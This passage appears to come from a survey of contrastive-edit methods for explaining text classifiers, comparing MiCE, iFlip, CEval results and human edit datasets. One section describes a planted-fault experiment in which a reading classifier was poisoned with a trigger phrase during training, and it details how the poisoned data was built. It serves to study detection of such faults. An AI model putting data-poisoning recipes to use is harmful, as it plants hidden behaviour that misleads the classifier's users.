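Wang and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on sentences about seven topics (SIB200) and Bible verses with six labels (TAXI1500). Compared with the same prompt before training, MACRO raised the flip rate by an average of 12.55% in relative terms and similarity by 3.13%. Qwen3-8B's average flip rate across languages rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on Bible verses, but Qwen3-4B's rose only from 0.61 to 0.63 on SIB200.

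Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred edits alone achieved much of this. MACRO had the higher average flip rate in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and fine-tuning in the other three. Overall, MACRO was ahead by 1.3% on flip rate and 3.5% on similarity. This supports a modest benefit from including rejected edits, but not the claim that preference optimisation is "essential". The clearest benefit was that MACRO reduced the share of texts copied unchanged by 58%, compared with 20% for fine-tuning. It also halved the share of edits written in the wrong language.

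The edit-size term in the score is necessary. Removing it for Qwen3-8B raised the flip rate on English SIB200 texts from 0.74 to 0.93 but lowered similarity from 0.66 to 0.35.

#### Where MACRO fails

These flip rates count any change of label. After training, Qwen3-8B changed the label for 72% of English Bible verses but reached the chosen contrast label for only 53%. In Swahili, it reached the chosen label for 8% of the verses.

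The claim that MACRO makes edits no larger is based on cosine similarity, but measured by edit distance, the edits did get larger in some languages. In Chinese, edit distance rose for all four models on both datasets. For Qwen3-8B on SIB200, it rose from 0.32 to 0.57 of the original's length, while similarity went from 0.68 to 0.70. For the same model's edits to Swahili Bible verses, edit distance rose from 0.69 to 1.25, while similarity stayed at 0.83.

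A model can also write the edit in English and then translate it, but this adds many changes unrelated to the label. Gemma3-4B's translated edits to Chinese SIB200 texts had an average distance of nearly 23 times the original length. Translation alone can't account for that much text, so the outputs probably contained other material. English also wasn't consistently the best language for finding edits, so there is often no reason to start with English. No native speakers rated the edits in any of the seven languages.

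### How prompting compares with infilling search

The methods differ in how many edits the classifier must check and in what else they need from it. The counts below exclude the runs needed to rank words and assume that each text fits into the classifier whole.

| Method | Edits checked per text | Access needed | Words that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 1 | Label | Any |
| iFlip, written feedback | Up to 6 | Label | Any |
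| iFlip, confidence | Up to 6 | Label and its probability | Any |
| iFlip, SHAP or LIME | Up to 6 | Output probabilities | Any, though the prompt lists some |
| MiCE | Up to 420 | Weights | Mainly the masked words |

iFlip is the more practical choice when the classifier's owner charges for each query or returns only labels. Ranking words with SHAP or LIME removes much of this advantage, because it can take hundreds of extra runs per draft. The language models themselves are also expensive. LLaMA3.3-70B has about 300 times as many parameters as MiCE's editor and ran on two H100s.

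McAleese and Keane recommend combining gradient-based methods with language models. The simplest way is to list important words in the prompt, but iFlip's results suggest that this constrains the model too weakly. A stronger version would fix every word outside the chosen positions and have the language model fill only the gaps, as MiCE does with T5. The model would have less freedom to rephrase, but a reader could see which words were candidates for change.

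Undoing changes one at a time could also shrink the language model's edit, but this works less well when the model has rephrased a whole sentence instead of replacing individual words.

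## How automatic edits compare with human edits and with one another

People can also edit a text until its label changes, and their edits show how small and natural such a change can be. Automatic edits are usually compared with two collections of human edits, one by crowd workers and one by researchers. Neither group saw a classifier's output, so both aimed to change the true label rather than a classifier's prediction.

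### How people made the edits

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected edited texts to use as training data. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only US residents with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%. The workers had to edit each text so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

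Two workers edited each of 2,500 film reviews. Over four weeks the researchers read every edit and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable edit. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers kept one edit at random and paired it with the original.

For SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, workers edited one sentence at a time and wrote a version for each of the two other labels. Three different workers then checked every edited pair. If they disagreed, the researchers decided. About 9% of the data failed these checks.

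In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes per review and four minutes per SNLI sentence. The pay was $0.15 per check and $0.65 per edit, which for reviews comes to about $7.80 an hour, slightly above the US federal minimum wage. The whole collection cost $10,778.14.

Many of the edits replace or insert an adjective, but some are subtler. One worker put "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. Another changed a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Workers also changed ratings, for instance from 3 stars to 8. MiCE's edit from 7/10 to 4/10 is similar, except that workers usually changed the opinions as well.

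Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, preferred experts to crowd workers. The experts edited test examples from ten datasets to test classifiers, and in most cases they had created the dataset they edited. Classifiers were kept out of the process because seeing a model's outputs will gradually bias an editor towards that model's quirks. An edit took one to three minutes for most datasets, but about 15 for grammatical parsing.

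The expert collection includes 488 film reviews. Researchers who had not written the edits labelled at least 100 reviews before and after editing, to check whether the edited reviews were simply harder to read. Their accuracy was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, which indicates that the experts had changed the true labels. BERT often missed the change, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%.

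Wang and colleagues list two more hand-edited datasets in their survey, one of short stories and one for question answering. The comparisons below use only film reviews and sentence pairs.

#### How much two people agree

People edit the same text differently, so no one human edit is the single correct answer. Kaushik and colleagues compared the edits two workers made to each review using Jaccard similarity, the number of positions both workers changed divided by the number at least one changed. The similarity averaged 25.5%. It was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest reviews, probably because a long review has more places to express the new opinion.

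A BERT classifier trained to tell the human-edited reviews from ordinary ones was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An automatic edit is therefore not necessarily worse than a human one just because a classifier can recognise it as edited.

### MiCE and the experts

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with the expert edits on 76 film reviews. They kept only reviews for which the expert's edit also changed their classifier's prediction.

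| | Experts | MiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Minimality | 0.149 | 0.179 |
| Fluency (target 1.0) | 1.01 | 0.949 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that MiCE's edits are comparable to human ones in size and fluency. That is roughly fair, but the comparison is less favourable to MiCE than it looks. The experts had the harder task, since they had to convince a reader, while MiCE only had to change one classifier's label. And because of how Ross and colleagues chose the reviews, every expert edit in the sample is also a successful contrastive edit. MiCE's edits were 20% larger on average, so on at least some of these reviews it missed a smaller edit that a person had found without access to the classifier.

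Ross and colleagues probably used only part of the expert collection. The full collection has 488 reviews, and about four fifths of the expert edits changed the label that another classifier assigned. If they had started from all 488, far more than 76 reviews should have met their condition.

#### Which words they changed

On average, MiCE changed 29.8% of the original tokens that the expert had changed. Ross and colleagues infer that MiCE and people generally edit different parts of a text. They don't consider this a flaw, because the two kinds of edit have different aims.

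However, two people also edit different parts of a text. The crowd workers' agreement is on another scale, but it can be converted. If two edits each change n words and share s of them, the Jaccard similarity is J = s/(2n − s), so the shared proportion is

s/n = 2J/(1 + J)

MiCE's figure counts changes to original tokens, so the most comparable figure for the workers is their 19.3% agreement on replacements alone. That converts to 2 × 0.193/1.193, or about 32%. By this estimate, MiCE shares nearly as many changed words with an expert as one crowd worker shares with another. Changing words at random would give an overlap of at most about 18%, given the size of MiCE's edits.

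The conversion is approximate, because it assumes edits of equal size and the two studies used different samples. Ross and colleagues also left out reviews where the expert's edit failed to change the prediction, which probably raised MiCE's overlap. In those reviews the classifier is responding to something other than what the expert changed, so MiCE's edits should differ most from a person's there.

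### CEval

*CEval*, a benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, evaluates four automatic methods and two groups of human editors, crowd workers and experts, on the same texts. It uses the 488 film reviews that both groups edited and SNLI pairs that crowd workers edited. The classifiers are BERT models with accuracies of 89% on film reviews and 90% on SNLI.

Nguyen and colleagues chose one method of each main type, each with reproducible code that works for any classification task. The methods were MiCE, CREST, the adversarial attack GBDA, and the language model LLAMA-2 with a simple one-example prompt. MiCE and GBDA use the BERT classifier to generate their edits. CREST checks its edits against a different model, and LLAMA-2 and the human editors have only the text and the instructions.

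These are the results on film reviews. Distance is in tokens and covers successful edits only. Quality is ChatGPT's average mark out of 5.

| Editor | Flip rate | Distance | Perplexity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 1.00 | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 0.97 | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 0.71 | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
| LLAMA-2 | 0.70 | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |
| Experts | 0.81 | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |
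| Crowd workers | 0.85 | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |

And these are the results on SNLI, for which there are no expert edits:

| Editor | Flip rate | Distance | Perplexity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 0.85 | 5.64 | 160 | 3.33 |
| GBDA | 0.94 | 4.85 | 143 | 2.16 |
| CREST | 0.39 | 3.53 | 60.9 | 2.72 |
| LLAMA-2 | 0.39 | 6.15 | 57.0 | 3.63 |
| Crowd workers | 0.75 | 4.06 | 72.1 | 3.58 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything. The methods that use the classifier change its label reliably but produce worse text, while the prompted language model produces better text but changes the label less reliably. CREST doesn't fit this pattern, since it had both a low flip rate and the lowest text quality on film reviews. The quality scores come from a language model, with the biases discussed earlier. But the difference in quality between MiCE and GBDA is large and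 appears on both datasets, which suggests that an editor trained to fill gaps produces better text than an attack that optimises each position separately.

#### What the human flip rates mean

It may seem odd that people changed the label less often than MiCE did. The reason is mostly the classifier. Suppose that every human edit changes the true label, and that the classifier is right 89% of the time on both versions of a review, with independent errors. Its prediction then changes when it is right both times or wrong both times:

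0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80

The experts' 81% and the crowd workers' 85% are about what perfect edits would achieve. The classifier is 90% accurate on SNLI, but it is probably much less accurate on edited SNLI text. Kaushik and colleagues trained a BERT model on the full SNLI training set, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% on original pairs to 64.3% on pairs that people had edited.

Human flip rates are therefore a useful baseline for any editor that doesn't consult the classifier, because they show how often a correct edit flips the classifier's prediction. LLAMA-2's flip rate was 15 percentage points below the crowd workers' on film reviews and 36 points below on SNLI. The classifier's mistakes can't explain gaps that large, so many of LLAMA-2's edits must also have failed to change the true label.

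The ranking also depends on the classifier that judges the edits. When Treviso and colleagues judged edits with a classifier that MiCE had not used, people did much better than MiCE on film reviews. Treviso and colleagues left the neutral label out of their SNLI tests because its meaning is subtle, so those results don't cover the full task.

#### Size

MiCE's successful edits to film reviews were the smallest of any automatic method, but still 31% larger than the experts' and 54% larger than the crowd workers'. This agrees with the comparison on 76 reviews and rests on many more texts. MiCE was also the only editor that produced a noticeable number of texts near the point where the classifier is undecided, which is an advantage when an edit is used as an explanation. The other editors, including the people, mostly pushed the classifier to near certainty. Nguyen and colleagues take this as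 a sign that the classifier is overconfident.

LLAMA-2's edits look very large at 73.9 tokens, but the average distance for the same setting is 58.0 in another of the benchmark's tables. The lower number probably includes failed edits. If so, the failures averaged only about 21 tokens, so LLAMA-2 tended to fail when it changed too little. Lowering its temperature to make its word choices less random hardly affected the flip rate, which stayed between 65% and 70%.

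#### Whether the human edits resemble each other

Crowd workers and experts must often have edited different places in the reviews. Their versions of a review differed from each other by 38.7 tokens on average, but from the original by only 29.3 and 25.0. If both groups had changed the same words and only chosen different replacements, their versions would have differed by about 29 tokens at most. The low agreement between crowd workers also suggests that people edited different places. Nguyen and colleagues' description of the two groups' edits as "highly similar" is therefore too strong, though they may be right that MiCE's edits are the closest to both.

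GBDA's edits and CREST's edits were far from each other and from all the others. These distances support Nguyen and colleagues' recommendation to use several methods to test how robust a classifier is.

#### Two examples

In the shortest review that every editor edited successfully, nearly all of them replaced "terrible" and "trash" with positive words. LLAMA-2 and the human editors also rewrote "screwed up". MiCE and CREST left it in place, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a failure to detect a negative phrase. Keeping the phrase makes the review less coherent, but knowing that the label changes while "screwed up" remains helps explain BERT's prediction. GBDA's replacement of the numbers "17 30" is a more serious fault because it makes the edit larger without adding any obvious information.

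The other example is a review that accuses a film of misusing quantum mechanics to justify "nonsensical" ideas. A crowd worker changed "nonsensical" to "wise" and added a closing sentence that called the film great and recommended it to everyone, but BERT still labelled the review negative. MiCE changed the label by inserting "excellent film" near the start, though it left much of the criticism in place. GBDA also changed the label, but its text is barely readable. The crowd worker's edit gives the better review, while MiCE's comes closer to explaining what BERT responds to. The failed human edit also exposes a mistake by the classifier that would never appear in the results of a search for successful edits.

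### Five methods on short texts

McAleese and Keane compared five methods on 1,000 texts each from SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and QNLI (questions paired with possible answers). The classifier was again BERT. HotFlip and CLOSS could change at most 30% of the tokens, and CLOSS ran without its embedding optimisation. Both versions of FIZLE used GPT-4-Turbo.

Similarity here is one minus the normalised edit distance, so a higher score means a smaller edit. The perplexity figures are medians, which limits the influence of a few extreme texts.

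| Method | Flip rate, SST-2 | Flip rate, QNLI | Similarity, SST-2 | Similarity, QNLI | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| FIZLE, naive | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |

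CLOSS had the highest flip rate on both datasets, and the language models wrote the most predictable text. This resembles CEval's result, which came from different methods. But the trade-off is mild on SST-2. GPT-4-Turbo changed 88% of the labels without access to the classifier, eight points below CLOSS, and its text had much lower perplexity. Sentiment in a single sentence usually depends on a few obvious words, so a competent reader can guess which ones matter.

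On QNLI, the naive version of FIZLE reached 42% and the guided version only 26%. McAleese and Keane suggest that for some datasets no method can reliably identify the important tokens without the classifier's gradients. This is plausible and fits the guided version's poor result, because that version is restricted to words that GPT-4-Turbo identifies as important. But the study has no human edits, so it doesn't show how many of FIZLE's failures were good edits that BERT misclassified. CLOSS's edit to the Super Bowl question succeeded even though the result made no sense, and a language model generating sensible questions will rarely produce such an edit.

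Three other features of the table need care:

- HotFlip's 63% on SST-2 may reflect its narrow beam of 15, since it did much better in Pope and Fern's tests after they had tuned it.
- Polyjuice, which can't aim for a label, often returned only the question on QNLI, so the researchers had to add the answer sentence back.
- Polyjuice had the lowest perplexity on SST-2, but it also made by far the largest edits.

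CLOSS is the best of these five for explaining a classifier whose weights are available. A prompted language model is a reasonable alternative if the edit has to read well and the task is simple sentiment classification.

### What later methods change

LLAMA-2 and GPT-4-Turbo are several generations old, and neither comparison let its language model correct a failed edit. Nguyen and colleagues, like McAleese and Keane, propose combining language models with information from the classifier, and iFlip has since done this in a simple form.

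With a 70-billion-parameter model, iFlip changed BERT's label on almost every film review, so sentiment edits can now combine fluent text with a high flip rate. On SNLI it still changed less than 70% of BERT's labels, compared with 85% for MiCE and 94% for GBDA in CEval. The setups differ too much for a direct ranking, since iFlip could edit only one sentence of the pair in each test. But prompted models have had difficulty with relations between two sentences in all of these studies, so the age of the models is unlikely to be the only cause.

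Edit size has improved less. Repeated attempts give a language model more chances to change the label but don't make it keep the original wording. The crowd workers' 25 tokens per review remain a useful target for any method, because people reached it with only a simple instruction to avoid unnecessary changes.

### Which edits make better training data

Human edits have a clearer advantage as training data. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on two sets of 3,400 reviews, one with only originals and the other with half originals and half edited versions. The table shows each model's accuracy on several kinds of test data.

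| Test data | Originals only | Originals and human edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Adding the edited texts to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary film reviews and raised it on everything else. Kaushik and colleagues attribute the gain to what people left unchanged. In the original reviews, "romantic" tends to occur with positive labels and "horror" with negative ones, and simple classifiers learn to rely on both words. People who reverse a review's verdict usually don't change its genre, so the combined data contains the same genre words with both labels, and those words stop being useful for prediction.

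Training on automatic edits can strengthen a classifier's reliance on shortcuts if the edits target those shortcuts. Suppose a training set includes the glowing review whose score MiCE changed to 4/10, now labelled "negative". A classifier trained on it learns to rely even more on the score and less on the praise. Ross and colleagues warn that using MiCE's edits as training data without careful selection and labelling could reinforce such biases.

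Language models don't have this problem when they edit without consulting a classifier. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) tested language models' edits as training data for detecting harmful language and found that people's edits worked better. Gardner and colleagues gave a reason to expect this in 2020. A program can reliably move a text across the true boundary between two labels only if it can already do the task. This was a strong objection to automatic editing then, but it weakens as language models get better at the tasks. Automatic editing can also be much faster, since MiCE needed about 15 seconds of computing time per review and a crowd worker needed five minutes.

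## What a successful edit shows about the classifier, and when it misleads

When an edit makes the classifier output the contrast label, anyone can confirm it by rerunning the classifier. If K is the set of changes, f(x_K) = y′ proves that together they are sufficient for the contrast label, as long as the rest of the text stays the same. This holds whichever method found the edit. But it doesn't prove that every change was necessary, that the same changes would work in another text, or that no other edit would have worked, and most misleading readings of contrastive edits assume one of these.

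### Sufficient changes and necessary ones

The film review's label changed when 4/10 replaced 7/10, but this doesn't show that the 7/10 made the review positive. Suppose a toy classifier adds up points and outputs "positive" if the total is above 0. The praise in the review is worth 3 points, "7/10" is worth 1 and "4/10" is worth −4. The praise alone is enough for a positive label, and the edit changes the label because "4/10" lowers the total to −1.

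| Version of the review | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Praise and 7/10 | 4 | Positive |
| Praise and 4/10 | −1 | Negative |
| Praise and no score | 3 | Positive |

Here the review would have been positive without any score. The edit worked because of the word it added, not the word it removed. Every replacement both removes and adds text, so deleting the original word without replacing it helps separate the two effects.

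Ross and colleagues suggest that when a review contains a score, their classifier may rely on the score alone. One edit can't establish that. The toy classifier also counts praise, so a review with 5 points of praise would stay positive even with a 4/10.

An edit with several changes can support more than one explanation, as happened with one mistake on the reading test. In the passage, George takes Mark up in his small plane and does tricks. Afterwards, Mark thanks him for "those two trips". When George is surprised, Mark explains that it was his first and his last. The classifier answered that Mark went up twice, but the correct answer is "only once". MiCE's edit corrected the answer by replacing "trips" with "tricks" in two places and shortening Mark's reply so that he no longer mentions a last trip.

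Ross and colleagues conclude that the joke caused the classifier's mistake, and that a developer might check whether it handles non-literal language. But the edit also removed the phrase "two trips", which a classifier could match to "twice" without processing the joke. Restoring "trips" while keeping the shortened reply, and then restoring the full reply while leaving "trips" out, would help to decide between these explanations. The same test checks whether an edit is subset-minimal, but here it is used to find the cause of a mistake.

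Whether a change matters elsewhere is a separate question, and a program can answer it without an editor. For a replacement of word a with word b, it can take every text that contains a and has the original label, make the replacement, and calculate

transfer rate = (texts that get the contrast label) / (texts changed)

If replacing "best" with "worst" changes the label in 60% of reviews that contain "best", the classifier depends heavily on that pair of words. If the label changes in only 2% of them, a successful edit mostly reflects something particular to that review, perhaps that the classifier was already undecided about it.

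### The ratings shortcut

Ross and colleagues noticed that many of MiCE's edits changed numerical ratings. To check this, they counted which words the edits removed and inserted most often relative to how common those words are. They were looking for simple patterns, so they used only the 902 edits, out of 5,000, with a minimality of at most 0.05, which allows at most 11 word changes in a 230-word review.

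For each word t, they calculated

removal ratio = (removals of t / all removals) / (occurrences of t / all tokens)

and the corresponding ratio for insertions. Without the division, common words such as "the" could top the list just because there are so many of them. If "7/10" made up one in 20,000 tokens but one in 200 removals, its removal ratio would be 100. Ross and colleagues left out words that occurred fewer than ten times, since a single removal can give a very rare word a huge ratio. These are the five words with the highest ratios in each category:

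| Direction of the edit | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Nine of the 20 entries are ratings or numbers that probably come from ratings, including four of the five words removed from positive reviews. These entries are much better evidence than the single 7/10 example because the pattern recurs across many reviews and in both directions.

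The words MiCE removes are probably more informative about the classifier than the words it inserts, because the classifier's gradients determine which words MiCE masks, whereas the replacements also reflect what the editor learned from labelled reviews.

The analysis covers only the 18% of reviews with the smallest edits, where a few words had a large effect, so it doesn't show how much ratings matter in the other 82%, many of which may not contain a rating. It would help to add the transfer rate by swapping high and low scores in every review that has one and measuring how often the score outweighs the text.

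### The planted fault

Ross and colleagues trained a reading-test classifier with the planted phrase "It is interesting to note that". Because its fault is known, it provides a clearer test than the ratings analysis, where nobody knew in advance what the classifier had learned.

To plant the phrase, they first looked for passages in which one sentence shared at least four consecutive words with the correct answer and did not overlap more with any wrong answer. Of the 87,866 training examples, 11,188 qualified. They then put the phrase in front of the matching sentence in enough of these to make up a tenth of the training data. They wanted the classifier to learn to choose whichever answer was nearest to the phrase.

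The faulty classifier's test accuracy stayed at 84%, probably because ordinary passages rarely contain the phrase "interesting to note that", but 17.2% of MiCE's edits for that classifier contained it.

One of these edits changed a passage about a strict father whose four children all went to university. The question asks how many went, and the classifier's answer changed from "All" to "Three". The edited passage still says that all of them went, but a new sentence says "It is interesting to note that three of them got good marks". Ross and colleagues conclude that the planted phrase and the word "three" together outweighed the explicit statement. The new sentence might have changed the answer even without the phrase, so deleting only the phrase would show whether it contributed.

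Highlighting the original passage could not have revealed the fault here, because the passage did not contain the phrase. Someone with access to the training data could still find the phrase by highlighting training passages, a tenth of which contain it. Edits have the greatest advantage over highlights for people who have only ordinary texts to test.

Ross and colleagues don't report how often MiCE's edits for the clean classifier contained the phrase, or how often the faulty classifier chose a wrong answer when the phrase came before it. The second figure would have measured the fault directly.

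### Patterns that come from the editor

The most serious objection to counting words in edits is that the editor may supply the pattern. The classifier accepts or rejects an edit, but it can only judge what the editor proposes. Suppose that a share a of the candidates contains some pattern, that a fraction s₁ of those candidates flips the label, and that a fraction s₀ of the other candidates does. The share of successful candidates that contain the pattern is then

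a·s₁ / (a·s₁ + (1 − a)·s₀)

If the pattern has no effect on the classifier, s₁ equals s₀ and the result is a. An editor that puts a harmless phrase into 17.2% of its candidates would therefore also put it into 17.2% of the successful ones. If the editor in the planted-fault test wrote the phrase in 10% of its candidates, the observed 17.2% would mean that candidates with the phrase were about 1.9 times as likely to succeed. At 5%, they would be nearly four times as likely. These estimates ignore MiCE's preference for small edits, which disfavors a six-word phrase.

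Ross and colleagues don't say which editor they used in this test, but their other editors trained on the same data as the classifier. This one probably trained on the altered data too, because an editor that had never seen the phrase would be unlikely to write it in one edit out of six. If so, a tenth of its training passages had the phrase near the correct answer, and its input identified the correct answer. It could therefore have learned to write the phrase next to any target answer.

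The individual edits are still valid, since each one changes the classifier's answer, but the 17.2% doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on the phrase. Conversely, an editor trained on clean data might never propose the phrase, and its edits would then not reveal the fault. The absence of a pattern from the edits is therefore weak evidence that the classifier hasn't learned it.

One check is to change the editor while keeping the classifier fixed. The code released by Ross and colleagues takes the editor as a separate setting, so this needs no change to the search. They had already run MiCE on film reviews using the released version of T5, with no extra training on labelled reviews, and it changed 99.5% of the labels. Repeating the word count on those edits would show whether ratings still stand out. It is equally useful to keep the editor and substitute a clean classifier, because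 any pattern that remains at the same rate probably comes from the editor.

A program can also insert the suspected pattern directly, for instance by putting the planted phrase before a sentence that mentions a wrong answer. This requires no editor, but someone must already have a pattern in mind. Edits are useful for suggesting such patterns, while direct insertion is better for measuring their effect.

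### Text that is merely strange

An edit may also change the label because the result is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. In one of MiCE's newsgroup edits, the original post discusses the history of a baseball stadium and is labeled "rec", for recreation. To change the label to "alt", which in this dataset covers a group about atheism, MiCE replaced several sports teams' names with "Atheists", so the post now mentions the New York Football Atheists.

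The edit may show that the classifier relies on a keyword and gives little weight to the surrounding discussion of stadiums. But few people have ever written a text like the edited one, so the classifier's response to it may be weak evidence of how it handles real posts. Average fluency scores don't help much in judging a single edit.

A MiCE edit might produce the contrast label just because the edited text is strange. Strangeness alone shouldn't favour a particular label, so if a classifier has six labels, a randomly chosen strange text has no special reason to be labelled "alt" rather than one of the other four new labels. But MiCE can try hundreds of candidates, and it aims for the label that was already in second place. Strangeness is an even more plausible explanation when there are only two labels, because any text that moves the classifier away from the original label gets the contrast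 label.

A control edit gives a better answer by changing the same words by the same amount, with replacements that are equally odd but unrelated to the contrast label. For example, if a post about the New York Football Plumbers also gets the label "alt", atheism is not the reason for that label. For sentiment, one can make similarly odd changes to positive and negative reviews. If these changes mostly turn positive reviews negative and rarely do the opposite, the classifier probably treats strange text as negative, and edits that turn reviews negative deserve more suspicion.

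Anyone looking for a pattern across many inputs should also find it useful to discard the edits with the most unusual fluency scores and count again. If the pattern remains, it is less likely to depend on strange text. Discarding every unusual edit from the start would hide faults that appear only in unusual text, and a developer whose classifier has to process garbled messages from real users needs to know about those faults.

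### Several edits for one prediction

Chemmengath and colleagues give two edits for the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says". Both change the label from science and technology to business. One replaces "technologies" with "jobs", and the other replaces "time" with "investment".

The two edits don't contradict each other, because either is enough to change the prediction, just as either wet wood or a lack of oxygen can stop a fire from starting. An edit misleads when a user sees only that one and takes it for the whole explanation. MiCE's edits overlap little with human ones, which suggests that many predictions have several good edits.

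Chemmengath and colleagues prefer the "jobs" edit because it is more intuitive. They think "investment" hardly changes the nature of the headline, which still mentions technologies. But that is a reason to find the "investment" edit more informative. It shows that the word "technologies" isn't enough to keep the original label once "investment" appears, which a reader might not have expected. Choosing the most intuitive edit favours explanations that match what people already believe about the topic, and it can hide behaviour that a developer needs to find.

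The choice of which edit to show also gives some power to whoever presents the explanation. Chemmengath and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could hide sensitive attributes so that users don't discover a bias. This is possible with any method that finds several edits and shows one. A company could show that its classifier responds to insults and leave out an edit in which only the name of an ethnic group changed.

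Running the search several times with different random seeds and showing all the distinct edits reduces this problem, but gives the user more to read. Combining edits from many inputs, as in the ratings analysis, is better for making claims about the classifier in general. A word that appears in one of four possible edits for each of 1,000 reviews will stand out in the total even if it seems unimportant in any single review.

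### Whether edits help people predict a classifier

An explanation should help someone predict how the classifier will label other texts. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations do this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One of their five methods, Decision Boundary, produces contrastive edits. It samples altered versions of a text and, among those the classifier labels differently, selects the one with the fewest changed words. It then shows at most the last four steps leading to that version, with the classifier's score at each step.

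The students first studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then guessed its output for other texts. They then studied the same examples with explanations and guessed again. In a second kind of test, they saw an explanation for the original text and predicted the classifier's output for a changed version. Hase and Bansal balanced the texts so that students could not succeed by guessing the true label.

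The students averaged 62.7% accuracy on film reviews before seeing any explanations. Their accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points after they saw the edits, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of about −15 to +11. The result gives no sign of a benefit, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. None of the other four methods had a statistically significant effect on text either. On tabular data, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.3 points, while the edits raised it by 5.3 points, which was not significant.

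Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students' ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them. This matters for the two user studies of CAT, which relied partly on such ratings. The 75 participants in these studies had backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics. They saw news headlines with edits from several methods and chose the original label from four topics or "Can't tell". They also rated how complete, sufficient, satisfying and understandable the explanations were.

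Participants did best with CAT, but there was no comparison group without explanations, and they could often have guessed the topic from the headline. One participant pointed out that the label of the edited text rules out an option, which raises the chance of guessing correctly at random from 25% to 33%. Another was unsure whether to guess the topic of the article or the classifier's prediction. The studies are reasonable evidence that people find CAT's edits easier to interpret than those of other methods, but they don't show that the edits help anyone predict the classifier's output for a new text.

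*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment that tested highlights rather than machine-written edits, but had participants edit texts themselves. The 173 participants worked with classifiers that label hotel reviews genuine or fake. The task is useful because people get it right only about 60% of the time, so they can't simply rely on their own judgement. For each review, participants guessed the classifier's output, then had three minutes to change that output by editing the review without altering the experience it described. They saw the classifier's response to every edit. Explanations were available for the 20 training reviews but not for the ten test reviews.

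The table shows the results for a BERT classifier. The last two groups saw highlights from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also saw the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each label.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
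| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and a word list | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved participants' guesses. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts. They still guessed only slightly better than chance. Experimenting with edits is apparently not enough to learn how a classifier of this kind will label a whole review.

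The word list did help, more than doubling the share of test reviews whose label people flipped. Arora and colleagues built it from BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other reviews, so it describes patterns that hold across many texts. Word counts from MiCE's edits provide a similar list. A summary of many edits could therefore plausibly be more useful than a few separate ones, although this experiment didn't test a list built from edits.

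Newer work often uses language models instead of people as the observers. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five such observers tried to predict a language model's behaviour on altered inputs, with and without its own written explanation. The explanations did not help at first. After training, they helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because their confident claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong. A contrastive edit avoids this error for the text it changes, since running the classifier on the edited text has already confirmed the result. A reader can still make the same mistake when generalising from the edit to other texts.

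Debugging may be easier than prediction, because a developer only has to notice that something is wrong. If 17.2% of edits contain a strange phrase, a developer who reads 20 edits has about an 88% chance of seeing it at least twice. But Ross and colleagues knew which phrase to count, and none of these user studies asked people to find an unknown fault from machine-written edits. A direct test would give developers a clean classifier and a faulty one with the same accuracy, show edits to only half of the developers, and measure how many in each group identify the fault.

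## When the model being explained is itself a large language model

A large language model can also be the classifier, as when a user asks it whether a review is positive or negative and treats its answer as the prediction. This changes contrastive editing in three ways: the label is part of a generated text, repeated runs can give different answers, and the same model can both make the prediction and write the edit that explains it.

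### Reading a label from generated text

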